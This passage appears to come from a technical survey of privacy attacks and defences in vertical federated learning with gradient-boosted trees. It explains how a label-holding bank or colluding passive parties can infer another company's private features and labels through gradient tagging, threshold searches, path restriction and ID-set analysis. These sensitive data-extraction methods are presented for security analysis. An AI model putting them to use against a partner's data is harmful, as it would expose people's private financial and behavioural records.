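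In the smallest setting, which uses base 2, the attacker placed all 1,860 tagged people correctly on all ten features. Each digit there belongs to one person, so the attacker doesn't need to search. Success fell when people had to share digits. The table shows three of the ten features, with the number of tagged people calculated from the reported success rates.

| People tagged | Feature with 33 bins | Feature with 5 bins | Feature with 2 bins |
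|---|---|---|---|
| 1,860 | 1,860 (100%) | 1,860 (100%) | 1,860 (100%) |
| about 2,780 | 2,784 (100%) | 1,458 (52%) | 1,047 (38%) |
| about 4,340 | 2,138 (49%) | 1,223 (28%) | 876 (20%) |
| about 6,960 | 2,379 (34%) | 1,370 (20%) | 1,340 (19%) |
| about 11,530 | 2,028 (18%) | 853 (7%) | 821 (7%) |

Weng and colleagues conclude that tagging more people exposes more of them, but at a lower success rate. Their detailed results support this only for the two features with more than 30 bins. For the other eight features, which have between two and six bins, the attacker recovered fewer people when it tagged more. When a feature has only two bins, each bin contains so many tagged people that the search often picks the wrong ones.

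A bank would probably do better to keep the smallest setting and tag different people in each tree. At 1,860 people per tree, it would need 13 trees to cover the 24,000 people in the training data, provided the retailer's bins stayed the same. FATE's default of five trees would expose 9,300 people, and an industrial model with hundreds of trees would expose all 24,000.

The distribution of the data made little difference. The success rate was above 95% on four synthetic datasets of 30,000 samples, with normal, binary, exponential and uniform distributions.

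### From bins to values

The bank can use customers whose data it already knows to turn bin order into value ranges, just as it can use them to help locate a hidden threshold. Weng and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew all the features of between 5 and 320 people. The attacker took the lowest and highest values among the known people in each bin as that bin's limits.

The attacker inferred every range of the two-bin and three-bin features from outside knowledge of five people. For the feature with 33 bins, the attacker inferred 11% of the ranges from 5 known people, 56% from 40, 83% from 80 and all of them from 320.

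These estimates can be too narrow. If the bank knows only that customer 6 is in the retailer's second bin and spends 600, this method gives a range of 600 to 600 for that bin, even though customer 3 is also in it and spends 300. Known customers are useful only if the attack has placed them in a bin, which the bank can ensure by tagging them first.

Weng and colleagues also trained a substitute classifier on the attacker's own features and the stolen bin orders. Its accuracy was 81.23%, the same as the original model's. They take this as a sign that the stolen information has high commercial value.

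The accuracy was the same whether the attacker knew 10 people or 320. This is expected because a tree uses only the order of the values. If the bank replaced the bins' true values with 1, 2, 3 and so on, it would get the same splits.

But the comparison shows little about how much the stolen features contributed, because there was no control model trained only on the attacker's own features. In SecureBoost experiments on what appears to be the same dataset, Cheng and colleagues built a single tree from the active party's features alone. It was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a first tree built from both parties' features. So the bank might have come close to 81.23% without stealing anything. The stolen orders could still be valuable for other purposes, such as predicting something the retailer never agreed to help with.

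### Is the attacker really semi-honest?

Weng and colleagues call their attacker semi-honest, another term for honest-but-curious. They argue that the attack follows the protocol because the messages have the usual form, training runs as normal, and the changes to the gradients are too small to harm the model much. But elsewhere in the paper they write that the attacker "maliciously encodes redundant information".

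The second description is more accurate, because the protocol requires the active party to encrypt the derivatives of the loss, and the attacker instead encrypts numbers designed to extract data. Li and colleagues likewise treat attackers who inject specially designed inputs as a separate, malicious kind. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) also classes the reverse sum attack as active.

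Security proofs for honest-but-curious parties therefore do not cover a bank that tags its gradients, though they should cover one that only studies the true sums. The retailer would not notice either, but an auditor with access to the bank's code or unencrypted gradients could find the tags. Studying the sums leaves no such evidence, because the bank can do it later, on a copy, without changing the training run.

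### Defences

Later attacks on federated trees have mostly targeted other channels. *TimberStrike* (2025), for example, reconstructs training data in horizontal federated learning. Recent work on gradient sums in vertical training has focused on defences.

Using fewer bins helps against a bank that follows the protocol, because larger groups are harder to identify from their sums. It also helps when tagged people share digits. Weng and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the number of bins, though it was still above 50% with about 30. But fewer bins don't help when each tag belongs to one person. Those tags worked perfectly even on the feature with two bins.

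Packing leaves less room for tags. In Chen and colleagues' SecureBoost+, the passive party can combine six packed totals, each covering both gradients and Hessians, in one ciphertext. A 960-bit tag would overflow into the neighbouring totals and corrupt them. But the active party chooses how many bits each gradient-Hessian pair gets and how many totals go into a ciphertext, so a dishonest bank could reserve more space. The retailer would have to calculate the proper settings itself and reject anything larger.

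Even then, the bank could round its gradients and Hessians to 23 binary places instead of 53. This would free 30 places in each, enough to tag 60 people per tree, or 6,000 over 100 trees. If the running totals were shuffled, as in SecureBoost+, the bank could use the tags to put them back in order, because each total includes everyone in the earlier totals for the same feature.

The bank could attach a cryptographic proof that lets the retailer check that each encrypted gradient has the agreed length and precision, but this would still allow tags within that precision. A proof that each gradient follows from the correct label and the current model would prevent this but take much more computation. The retailer could also add random digits to each sum, below the precision that the gain formula needs. This would scramble tags in the unused digits with little computation, but it would not hide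 the sums themselves, so the bank could still make inferences from the true gradients.

Weng and colleagues doubt that secret-sharing the list of people at each node would stop their attack, because the tags would remain in the sums. They also reject differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person, because they say it cannot protect the order of a whole dataset. That rejection seems hasty, since the order consists of individual people's positions, and adding noise to bin membership can make each position uncertain, though it reduces accuracy somewhat.

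The more thorough solution is to keep the bank from decrypting every sum, as in the secure comparison that Cheng and colleagues suggested. *Guard-GBDT* (2025) does this by keeping the gradients and gains in secret shares and revealing only the winning split to its owner.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the passive party compares its own splits and reports only the best. The active party adds noise to the gradients before sending them. The passive party designs most of this noise to cancel when it sums the gradients on the left-hand side of each cut. Because the active party sees the noise, it could look for groups of people over which it cancels. Zhang and colleagues add a further random component to make this harder, but this also makes the split scores less exact. In their strictest setting, an attacker trying to infer the passive party's features was right 52% of the time.

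Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos use trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In one version, every party has such a processor, and the passive party's processor decrypts the gradients and reports only that party's best score. In the other, only the active party has one, and the passive party sends its sums to the sealed part, which compares them and releases only the best split.

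Both versions are also faster because they replace Paillier with encryption that takes much less computation. Training on 100,000 samples took 1,697 seconds with SecureBoost, 314 seconds with trusted hardware at every party and 323 seconds with it only at the active party. The data sent fell from 307 MB with SecureBoost to 9 MB and 33 MB, respectively. The retailer has to trust the hardware, though, and researchers have found ways to attack Intel's SGX, the type used in these tests. Even if the hardware works as intended, the bank still receives the ID set for every split it chooses.

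## What does routing a record through the tree reveal at prediction time?

The bank wants to use the finished model on people who were not in the training data. Suppose a new applicant, customer 9, has an income of 45 and spends 720 a month at the retailer. The bank knows the income but not the spending. It holds the shape of the tree, its own split and the leaf weights, but only the retailer can look up record 1.

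In the prediction procedure that Cheng and colleagues designed for SecureBoost, the bank coordinates every step:

1. The bank sees that the root belongs to "retailer, record 1". It sends the retailer the record number and customer 9's ID.
2. The retailer looks up the record, finds "monthly spend at most 600", checks its own figure for customer 9 and answers "right".
3. The bank owns the right-hand node. Customer 9's income is below 60, so the bank moves left.
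4. The bank reaches a leaf with a weight of 2, which means a default probability of about 0.88.

When there are several passive parties, the bank asks the one that owns the next split. It repeats the procedure for each tree and adds up the weights.

Besides the score, the bank learns that customer 9 spends more than the hidden threshold, and therefore more than customers 3, 5, 6 and 8. During training, the bank could make such comparisons only among the eight shared customers, but prediction lets it include anyone the retailer has on file.

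Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fed-EINI* that this is why the retailer has to keep its feature names secret. If the bank knew that a split tested whether someone was on a blacklist, it could assume that the smaller branch held the blacklisted people and infer from each answer whether an applicant was one of them.

### How the answers add up

An applicant passes at most three splits in a tree of depth three. With FATE's default of five trees, the bank gets at most 15 answers per applicant, some of them from its own splits. With 100 trees of the same depth, it could get 300.

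Answers from different trees narrow the range when they concern the same feature. Suppose customer 10 spends 450, and so goes left at the 600 threshold in the first tree and right at 300 in a later tree. If the bank can link the two splits, it can place customer 10 in the same group as customer 6, above customers 3, 5 and 8 and below the rest.

Each applicant whose spending the bank already knows also helps it infer what other customers spend. In the earlier example, the bank used customers whose spending it knew to place the first threshold between 600 and 650. If an applicant submits receipts showing a monthly spend of 620 and goes right, the threshold must be below 620. This lowers the upper bound on monthly spending from 650 to 620 for every customer who went left, including people the bank scored months ago.

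Scoring the same customer twice reveals nothing new if neither the model nor the data has changed. But banks often rescore existing customers. If customer 9 goes right in February and left in March, the bank learns that this customer's spending has fallen below the threshold. A newly trained model with different thresholds would also give the bank new information about existing customers.

These examples assume the bank asks only about splits on the applicant's path. The retailer cannot easily check this, because it doesn't see the bank's features. A bank that broke the protocol could send any ID with any record number.

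This would fill gaps left by training. In the earlier example, customers 5 and 8 never reached the lower node that the retailer split at 300. At prediction time, the bank could ask the retailer to apply that node's record to both of them. They would go left, and the bank would learn that they spend less than customer 6. A split deep in the tree can therefore reveal as much as one at the root.

Some designs might reveal extra answers even if no party cheats. In the NVIDIA system that Xu and colleagues describe, each participant applies its own splits and the system combines the results. If a participant answered for all its splits at once to save time, the active party would see answers from parts of the tree that the record never reached. In a full tree of depth three, it could see seven answers instead of three.

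The retailer can limit the damage by logging requests, capping their number and refusing requests about people with no open application. It can also check whether a person would have passed its own splits higher up the tree, if it knows how the nodes connect.

### Searching for the threshold

So far the bank has had to rely on people whose spending it already knows. Li and colleagues describe a more direct search, in which the attacker runs made-up records through the model and observes where they end up.

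In one example, the attacker wants to find a threshold on age, which it assumes lies between 0 and 100. It creates eleven records with ages 0, 10, 20, up to 100, and sets its own features so that the records reach the node with that threshold. If the records aged 0 and 10 end up in one group of leaves and the older ones in another, the threshold must lie between 10 and 20. The attacker then spreads eleven new records across that interval, one year apart, and repeats the test until the interval is as narrow as it wants. It takes the midpoint as its estimate.

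A batch of m evenly spaced records divides the interval into m − 1 parts. If the attacker starts with a range from L to U and wants a precision of ε, the number of batches it needs for one threshold is

n = ⌈ log((U − L)/ε) / log(m − 1) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. It multiplies this by the number of nodes it wants to attack.

Li and colleagues tested the search on FATE with three small datasets. In the Vehicle dataset, the features ranged from −1 to 1, the attacker wanted a precision of 10⁻⁷, and each batch contained 401 records. The formula gives log(2 × 10⁷)/log(400) = 2.8, which rounds up to 3 batches per threshold. The victim owned 102 nodes, so the total should be 306, which is the number they report. The formula also matches their figures for the other two datasets:

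| Dataset | Victim's nodes | Precision | Queries (batches) | Records per batch | Total records | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 102 | 10⁻⁷ | 306 | 401 | 122,706 | 5 h 22 min |
| Iris | 15 | 10⁻² | 30 | 401 | 12,030 | 31 min |
| Breast cancer | 15 | 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 201 | 12,060 | 32 min |

The paper counts each batch of records as one query, so its 306 queries against Vehicle contain 122,706 records, while the dataset has only 946. This makes the attack much more conspicuous than 306 single-record queries would be. The attacker used large batches because FATE spent most of the running time reading and writing log files. An attacker more worried about detection could send one record at a time, each halving the interval that contains the threshold. This would take 25 records per threshold, or 2,550 in all, but many more rounds.

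The attacker could also accept less precision. At a precision of 10⁻², the Vehicle attack needed one batch per node and took under two hours. Greater precision helps only if some people's values lie close to the threshold.

The attacker can then apply the thresholds to the training customers' paths, which it already knows. In the bank's case, with thresholds of 300 and 600, the attacker would learn that customers 3, 5 and 8 spend at most 300, customer 6 spends between 300 and 600, and the others spend more than 600. With a few hundred batches, it can therefore put numeric bounds on the values of the entire training set, not just their order.

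Li and colleagues say that they can fully recover the range for each training input, but they measured the number of queries and the time, not the width of the ranges. The width depends on how often the model splits on a feature. In the Iris test, the victim had two features and 15 nodes across 15 trees. If several of those nodes used nearly the same threshold, the ranges would still be wide.

### When the retailer looks up its own values

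The search requires the attacker to choose the victim's feature values. In the published algorithm, the attacker generates complete records, divides them into attacker features and victim features, and submits both parts for prediction. Li and colleagues could do this easily because they controlled both sides of the experiment.

In a real deployment, the active party normally sends a sample ID, and each passive party supplies its own feature values for that sample (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*). SecureBoost works this way too. The bank can therefore make up an income for customer 9, but it cannot make the retailer use a made-up spend of 450 for that customer.

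The original attack would still work if the retailer accepted complete test records from the bank, for example while the two companies were checking a new installation. A retailer that allows this should use a different model for testing, or at least different thresholds.

Otherwise, the bank has to search among real people. If it knows how much 1,000 of the retailer's customers spend, it can sort them by spending and ask about the one in the middle. If that person goes left, the threshold is at least as high as their spending, and the bank continues with the upper half. About ten requests are enough to find the two customers whose spending is closest to the threshold on either side. As in training, the gap between those two customers' spending limits how precisely the bank can locate the threshold. If spending were spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, that gap would typically be about 2.

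That is far less precise than 10⁻⁷, but it may be enough for the bank. An honest bank could test only the known people who reach the node, but a bank that sends record numbers out of turn could test all 1,000 at any node. Testing known people from the training data reveals nothing new at nodes they reached in training, because the bank already has those answers.

The bank might also create the values it needs. Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags (2022), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction*, suggest that an active party could collude with a few employees whose data both companies hold. They proposed this for attacks on other kinds of models, but it would work here too. An employee could spend 500 at the retailer in one month and, depending on the answer, 250 or 750 in the next. Seven rounds would narrow a range of 0 to 1,000 to one about 8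 wide. With enough employees, the bank could test many amounts in a single month.

This works for spending or the number of store visits. It would be much harder for age or a history going back several years. The threshold search is therefore a serious threat to features that people can change easily or that the bank already knows for many people. For other features, Li and colleagues' figures overstate what a bank could do against a retailer that looks up its own data.

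### Inference from the predicted class alone

The companies could try to hide the path, so that the bank receives a prediction but no left-or-right answers. Luo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on such a protocol, studied how much the prediction itself reveals.

The path restriction attack assumes that the active party knows the complete tree, including the other parties' thresholds, because that party needs to understand and justify the model's decisions. The parties compute each prediction securely and reveal only the predicted class. The active party then uses that class and its own features to rule out paths through the tree.

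In their example, a bank knows that an applicant is 25 and has an income of 2,000. A fintech company knows the applicant's deposit. The tree has five paths, and the model predicts class 1:

| Path through the tree | Class at the leaf | Fits the bank's data? | Fits class 1 as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age up to 30, deposit up to 5,000, then left at a split of the bank's | Other | Yes | No |
| Age up to 30, deposit up to 5,000, then right at the same split | 1 | No | No |
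| Age up to 30, deposit over 5,000 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Age over 30, then left | Other | No | No |
| Age over 30, then right | 1 | No | No |

The bank's own data narrows the five possible paths to two, and the predicted class narrows them to one. The bank then knows that the applicant has a deposit of more than 5,000, although the fintech company never disclosed this.

The attacking bank's algorithm visits each node once. It follows only the branch that fits the applicant at the bank's own nodes, and both branches at the other company's nodes. It then discards every leaf whose class differs from the prediction. If several paths remain, the bank picks one at random, though it can still be certain of the answer to a particular split if all the remaining paths agree on it.

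Luo and colleagues tested the attack on four public datasets with 20 to 59 features. They trained trees of depth five and gave the target 10% to 60% of the features. They measured the share of the target's feature values that the attacker placed on the correct side of a split, averaged over ten trials. They compared the attack with choosing a path at random, since a guess at a single split has two possible answers.

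The attack beat random choice and generally became less accurate as the target held more of the features, except on the motor-diagnosis dataset, where accuracy stayed stable or rose slightly. That dataset has eleven classes, so each class appears at relatively few leaves and a prediction rules out most of the tree. Luo and colleagues conclude that the attack can infer most branches correctly when there are many classes. A bank that predicts only "default" or "no default" can infer less this way, because each class appears at more of the leaves.

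The method does not extend easily to a random forest, where each tree votes for a class and the parties reveal the vote shares. If 40 of 100 trees vote for one class, about 10²⁸ combinations of trees could have cast those votes. Luo and colleagues instead had the attacker train one neural network to imitate the forest and another to guess the missing features, so that the imitation produced the observed votes. This requires many predictions, which an active party can collect over weeks or months. When the target held 10% of the features, the guesses fell on the correct side of more than 80% of the splits in the bank-marketing and motor-diagnosis datasets.

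Revealing only the predicted label does not protect a tree against the path restriction attack, which needs no other output from the model. Jiang and colleagues found that this defence made their own reconstruction attack much less accurate without reducing the model's accuracy, but they tested only logistic regression and neural networks. Their attack gradually adjusts its guesses to bring the model's output closer to the observed score, which doesn't work on a tree because the output changes in jumps.

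*PRIVEE* (2025) proposes altering the confidence scores before the active party sees them, and describes the method as model-agnostic. But in its setting, each party computes a partial score and a trusted coordinator combines them. In SecureBoost, the bank receives the retailer's answers before there is a score to alter.

### Hiding the path

The prediction protocol in Pivot, a system by Wu and colleagues, removes the step-by-step questions. Each party crosses out the leaves that its own data rules out, and encryption hides which leaves it crossed out.

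The example tree has three leaves. The retailer starts with an encrypted 1 for each leaf. Customer 9 spends more than 600, so the retailer multiplies the first entry by 0 and the others by 1. It sends the encrypted list to the bank, which does the same using the applicant's income:

| Leaf | Weight | Hidden value after the retailer's turn | Hidden value after the bank's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend up to 600 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
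| Spend over 600, income up to 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Spend over 600, income over 60 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Only one 1 remains, at the leaf where customer 9 belongs. Without decrypting anything, the bank multiplies each value by its leaf's weight and adds the results to get an encrypted 2. Each company holds only part of the secret key, so they must decrypt the answer together. The bank never learns which entries the retailer changed.

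The companies have to add fresh randomness each time they update the list. With Paillier encryption, multiplying an encrypted value by 0 means raising its ciphertext to the power of 0, which always gives 1. Without fresh randomness, the bank could recognise the crossed-out leaves by looking for ciphertexts equal to 1.

For boosted trees that predict a number, Wu and colleagues add up the encrypted results of all the trees and decrypt only the total, so no party sees the output of a single tree. The work grows with the number of splits and parties because the list has to pass through every party.

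Chen and colleagues' Fed-EINI uses the same observation that the answer is the one leaf no party can rule out. Each party finds its candidate leaves separately and in parallel, and the parties combine their lists in a single encrypted exchange. Encrypting the step-by-step procedure instead would require fully homomorphic encryption, which supports both addition and multiplication of encrypted numbers but is much slower.

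Fed-EINI is mainly intended to let the passive party disclose what its features mean. It cites American and European rules on explaining decisions, and a Chinese financial standard that sets requirements for interpreting a model's features. A bank also needs the feature names to show, for example, that its credit model does not use gender. Fed-EINI lets the passive party disclose these names without showing the bank each applicant's path.

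Chen and colleagues report that Fed-EINI, which hides a record's path through the tree, cut prediction time by more than 38% compared with SecureBoost. Cheng and colleagues had expected hiding the path to make prediction much less efficient. The encryption adds work, but the parties no longer have to wait for each other at every split, so there seems to be little reason to keep the step-by-step procedure for speed. The bank still keeps what it learned during training, however, so Fed-EINI mainly protects new applicants.

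More recent papers cover private prediction with trees more generally. *Kangaroo* (2025) concerns large trees and wide-area networks, where each exchange of messages takes longer. *Silent Guardians* (2026) extends a private prediction protocol to boosted trees by adding random masks that sum to zero, one to each tree's output. If two trees give 2 and −0.5, for example, the protocol could add 7 to the first and subtract 7 from the second. The client would see 9 and −7.5, which hide the individual outputs but still add up to 1.5.

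### What the output still implies

None of these protocols can hide what follows from the prediction itself. In the example tree, suppose the bank knows that an applicant's income is 45. Only two leaves are then possible, with weights of −2 and 2. A score of 2 means that the applicant spends more than the threshold, and a score of −2 means that the applicant does not, so the bank can infer the retailer's answer from the score.

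If the income is 90, the score is −2 however much the applicant spends, so encryption protects the retailer's answer. But six of the eight training customers have incomes of 60 or less, so for most people like them the encrypted protocol would hide nothing from the bank. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' security guarantee, which is only that the parties learn nothing beyond the model and the prediction.

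Adding trees makes the inference harder but does not always prevent it. If the bank's own features narrow each tree to four possible leaves, a boosted model with five trees has only 1,024 possible totals, and the bank can check which one matches the exact score. With 20 trees there are about 10¹² combinations, but the bank could split the trees into two groups of ten, list about a million totals for each, and look for a pair that adds up to the score. With 100 trees there are about 10⁶⁰ combinations, far more than the number of different scores at ordinary precision, so a single score would fit a great many of them. Rounding the score, or returning only a yes or no, would create the same ambiguity in smaller models.

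Luo and colleagues doubt that differential privacy can solve the problem, because it would require the model to give nearly the same prediction whatever the applicant's record contained, which would make the model useless. The argument is convincing for strong guarantees, although a small amount of noise might still leave the bank less certain about an applicant.

Luo and colleagues also suggest that the parties could run the attack inside secure hardware and withhold any prediction that reveals too much. In the example, a strict rule would withhold the score of everyone with an income of up to 60. The check might be more practical for a large model, where fewer predictions point to a single path, but they warn that it could add a lot of computation.

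In an enhanced version of Pivot, the parties instead keep the thresholds and leaf values secret even from each other. They give the root a hidden marker of 1. At each split, they use secret shares to compare the applicant's value with the threshold, then pass the marker to the correct child and a 0 to the other. At the end, only the correct leaf has a 1. The bank can no longer tell which leaves fit a prediction, so it can't rule out paths directly.

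This version was faster than the basic one for trees of depth two but slower from depth three onwards, because the parties have to make a secure comparison at every split. The bank also can no longer inspect its own model. If two applicants with identical bank data received different scores, the bank could still infer that the retailer's data on them differs.

A bank that breaks the protocol can learn more from an encrypted prediction by lying about its own features. For the applicant with an income of 90, it can enter 45 instead. The score will then depend on the retailer's split and reveal which side of it the applicant falls on.

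Wu and colleagues propose guarding against such behaviour by having each party commit to an encrypted copy of its data in advance and prove that it uses the same data at every step. This would stop the bank from trying several incomes for one applicant, but would not show that the committed income was true.

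## What can a party without labels infer about other parties' features?

A passive party has neither the labels nor the secret key. But the bank sends it a list of the people at each node it helps to split, and that list may result from a split on another party's feature.

Suppose a telecom company with the same eight customers joins the bank and the retailer as a second passive party. None of its features improve the model, so the tree stays the same, and the root split is still the retailer's "monthly spend at most 600". The bank then asks the telecom company to evaluate the right-hand node and sends it the list {1, 2, 4, 7}. The telecom company can infer that customers 3, 5, 6 and 8 went the other way, so it knows how the retailer's feature divides all eight customers.

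In many systems, the active party broadcasts the ID set of each node it wants to split, as *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) describes. A passive party that owns the split that produced a node can also work out that node's ID set without receiving it.

### Guessing the feature

The telecom company can compare the division with its own columns, such as monthly phone bills:

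| Customer | Phone bill | In the list {1, 2, 4, 7}? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | no |
| 5 | 20 | no |
| 3 | 25 | no |
| 4 | 48 | yes |
| 6 | 52 | no |
| 2 | 55 | yes |
| 7 | 60 | yes |
| 1 | 70 | yes |

A cut between 25 and 48 would put every customer except customer 6 on the correct side, so the hidden feature may be related to spending. This is weak evidence with only eight customers, because an unrelated column would match at least this well about 23% of the time. With 10,000 customers in two equal groups, the best cut on an unrelated column would rarely match more than 52% of them, so even a 60% match would be a clear sign of a connection.

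The telecom company learns most about customers whose phone bills differ from those of most people in their group. It already knew that customer 6 had a fairly high phone bill, and now it knows that the hidden feature places this customer with people whose bills are mostly low.

Sometimes two companies hold the same feature. If the bank split the root by age and the telecom company also had everyone's age, the telecom company's age column would match the split perfectly. The telecom company could then place the bank's threshold between two neighbouring ages in its own data, which would reveal something about the model but nothing new about the customers.

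Small groups can be more revealing. If the tree isolated the 12 customers who bought glucose test strips and the bank then asked for a split of either those 12 or the remaining customers, the telecom company would learn who the 12 were. If its call records showed that nine of them regularly phoned the same diabetes clinic, it could make a guess about the other three.

### What the telecom company cannot tell

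The list {1, 2, 4, 7} does not show whether the split used the retailer's spending data or the bank's income data. With only two parties, each would know whose data was used. If the bank had split the root with "income at most 20", the retailer would have received customers 2 to 8 and known that one of the bank's features separated customer 1 from the others. Passive parties can therefore learn about the label holder's features too.

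The list also leaves out the feature's name, the threshold and the direction. The phone bills suggest that customers 1, 2, 4 and 7 are the higher spenders, but the telecom company cannot be sure. Some of this depends on the software. For example, messages that number the left and right children differently reveal the direction. In Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, the split owner returns the left-hand list only to the bank. If the owner sent the list directly to every party, they would all know who owned the split.

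The telecom company can still link splits across trees, much as the bank does. If it learns that the retailer's later split at 300 separates customers 3, 5 and 8 from the rest, it can see that this group shares no customers with {1, 2, 4, 7}. If it assumes from this that both splits use the same feature, it can place customer 6 between the two groups, though it does not know which group has the higher values. If it also knows that customer 1 outspends customer 3, it has the same ranking as the bank.

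A party without labels misses many of the other divisions. In the example, the bank then separates customer 7 from customers 1, 2 and 4 by income. Each resulting group contains only one class, so the bank has no reason to ask anyone to split them, and the telecom company never learns that customer 7 was separated from the other three. As Takahashi and colleagues note, a passive party sees the members of a leaf only if it owns the split just above that leaf.

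In a full tree of depth three, the telecom company would receive the lists for the seven nodes that the parties split, but not for the eight leaves, because no one splits those. If it owned none of the splits, it could see the results of only three of the seven. It could then sort people into four groups, while the bank could sort them into eight. At depth six, it would see the results of 31 of 63 splits. SecureBoost+ reveals more to passive parties because it sends the result of each split to all of them.

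The telecom company also learns nothing from cuts that the bank considers but does not choose. The company adds up ciphertexts for its own features and never sees the retailer's sums, even in encrypted form. It therefore cannot use the methods that let the bank infer bin order from gradient sums.

### What prediction requests reveal

Requests at prediction time also reveal which way a customer went at other parties' splits. Suppose the telecom company owned a split below the root's right-hand branch. If the bank asked it about customer 9, a new applicant, the telecom company would learn that customer 9 had gone the same way at the root as customers 1, 2, 4 and 7, without seeing customer 9's spending.

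*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning based on Full Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) describes a further risk with three or more participants. A passive party that eavesdrops on messages between the active party and the others could work out the final prediction, even if it took no part in the splits. The paper proposes limiting each prediction to one exchange between the active and passive parties. Eavesdropping goes beyond honest-but-curious behaviour, and ordinary network encryption would stop the telecom company from reading the messages.

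### When passive parties collude

If the retailer and the telecom company tell each other which splits they own, both know that the remaining ones belong to the bank. Each also knows the final divisions that its own features made, so if they share these, they miss only the bank's splits just above the leaves. In the example, neither would learn that the bank had separated customer 7.

Some protocols avoid sending the lists. *Large-Scale Secure XGB for Vertical Federated Learning* (2020), for instance, treats the distribution of people over the nodes as information that no party should see. But Xie, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Efficient Learning Framework For Federated XGBoost Using Secret Sharing* that a passive party that owns every split between the root and a leaf can still use its own data to work out who is in that leaf. Colluding parties could do the same for any path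 if they own all its splits between them.

Xie and colleagues close this gap by letting only the label holder split the root of each tree, so that no group of passive parties owns a complete path. They assume that the passive parties may all collude with each other but that the label holder never joins them.

If colluding parties made all the splits leading to a leaf, they learn nothing about other parties' features from knowing which samples it contains. That knowledge becomes useful once they also know what the tree predicts for the leaf.

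### When the finished tree is public

Pivot encrypts the ID sets throughout training, but in its basic version every party then receives the complete tree, including the features, thresholds and predicted classes. Wu and colleagues show that colluding parties can combine this tree with their own data to infer private training data. Pivot's security guarantee does not rule out this inference.

In their example, one company holds incomes and the labels, another holds ages, and a third holds deposits. The tree first splits people at age 30. For people over 30, the only other test is whether their deposit exceeds 5,000. For the rest, the tree tests income, and on one side of that split it also tests whether the deposit exceeds 5,000. Both deposit tests assign class 2 to deposits up to 5,000 and class 1 to larger ones.

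In the first leak, the age and deposit companies collude to infer the labels:

1. The age company lists the training customers who are over 30. Everyone starts at the root, so this is exactly the group in the right-hand node.
2. The deposit company divides the list at 5,000.
3. The companies look up the two leaves in the published tree. They infer that people with deposits up to 5,000 are in class 2 and the others in class 1.

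The accuracy depends on leaf purity, the share of a leaf's samples that belong to its most common class. If 90% of the people in a leaf are in class 2, the companies are right about 90% of them.

The same method fails for people aged 30 or under, because the income split lies on their path. The colluding companies know the income threshold from the published tree, but they don't know anyone's income. They could still infer a person's label if every leaf the person might have reached had the same class.

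In the other leak, the income and age companies collude against the deposit company:

1. The age company lists the training customers aged 30 or under.
2. The income company keeps those on the side of its split that leads to the deposit test. The two companies now know exactly who reached that test.
3. The income company, which has the labels, divides these people by class. The companies infer that those in class 2 have deposits of up to 5,000 and those in class 1 have more.

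Suppose 100 people reach this test, 60 of them have deposits of up to 5,000, and both leaves are 90% pure. The smaller-deposit leaf contains 54 people in class 2, and the other leaf contains 4. The companies are right about 54 of the 58 people in class 2 (93%) and 36 of the 42 people in class 1 (86%). If they had guessed that everyone had a small deposit, they would have been right 60% of the time.

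Training reveals none of this because no company can see which people reach a node. The colluding companies reconstruct those groups afterwards from their own columns. They learn from the published tree which class each leaf predicts and what threshold the deposit company used.

The inference about deposits fails if a company outside the collusion owns another split on the path, because the colluders then don't know exactly who reached the deposit test. It also fails if both leaves predict the same class. The income and deposit companies likewise cannot use this tree to infer the ages of people whose income would lead to the deposit test, because the prediction for these people depends only on the deposit.

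The age company could not infer deposits on its own because it has no labels. It would need the label holder's help or another source of labels, such as public insolvency records. But with only two companies, the label holder needs no help because it owns every split the other company does not own.

The age company could also infer other parties' features from predictions. Wu and colleagues' security proof treats the predicted class as public. If the age company sees that class, it can use the path restriction attack to rule out paths for a new applicant, as the bank did earlier. Pivot's enhanced version prevents this by hiding the thresholds and the leaves' classes.

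### Evidence

No published experiment appears to measure how well one passive party can infer another's features from a federated tree. The protocol implies that the telecom company learns how some of the other parties' features divide its customers. It is unknown how often the company could identify such a feature in real data or estimate a customer's value for it.

Wu and colleagues say the two leaks they describe work "with high probability", but their experiments measure model accuracy and system speed, not the leaks. Cheng and colleagues mainly use leaf purity, which concerns the labels, to describe what passive parties can learn.

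The only prediction-time attacks by one passive party on another listed in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* are against neural networks and graph networks, and the survey identifies threats among several parties as a research gap. In one of these attacks, by Yang and colleagues, a passive party submits chosen inputs and adjusts its guesses based on how the score changes. This would be difficult with a tree because its output changes in jumps, and in SecureBoost the passive party does not receive the score. More recently, *PRIVEE* extended its analysis to any number of parties, but the attacker is still the active party, and the paper treats collusion only as an additional risk.

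Takahashi and colleagues come closest to the missing test of whether ID sets help a passive party predict other parties' columns better than it could from its own data alone. They gave a passive party half the features in each of nine datasets and tested how well it could infer the labels from ID sets. They used only two parties, but note that the attacker's position would be the same if the other half were split among several parties. The same set-up could be used to test how well the passive party predicts the other parties' columns.

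## How do the sample IDs in each node give away labels?

The bank encrypts its gradients so that the retailer cannot read who defaulted. But the bank uses the labels to choose the splits, and a good split separates defaulters from non-defaulters, so anyone who sees the resulting groups learns something about the labels.

In the example, the retailer owns the root split, so it knows which people are on each side. The left group, {3, 5, 6, 8}, contains no defaulters, and three of the four people in the right group, {1, 2, 4, 7}, defaulted.

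The gain formula makes the connection explicit. In the first tree, everyone starts with the same predicted probability, a. Suppose a cut sends n_L people left and n_R people right, out of n in total, and that the shares of defaulters on the two sides are θ_L and θ_R. If λ and γ are 0, the formula simplifies to

gain = n_L n_R (θ_L − θ_R)² / [2n · a(1 − a)]

For the root split this gives 4 × 4 × 0.75² / (2 × 8 × 0.25) = 2.25, as before. Among cuts that produce the same group sizes, the bank always picks the one with the biggest difference in default rates.

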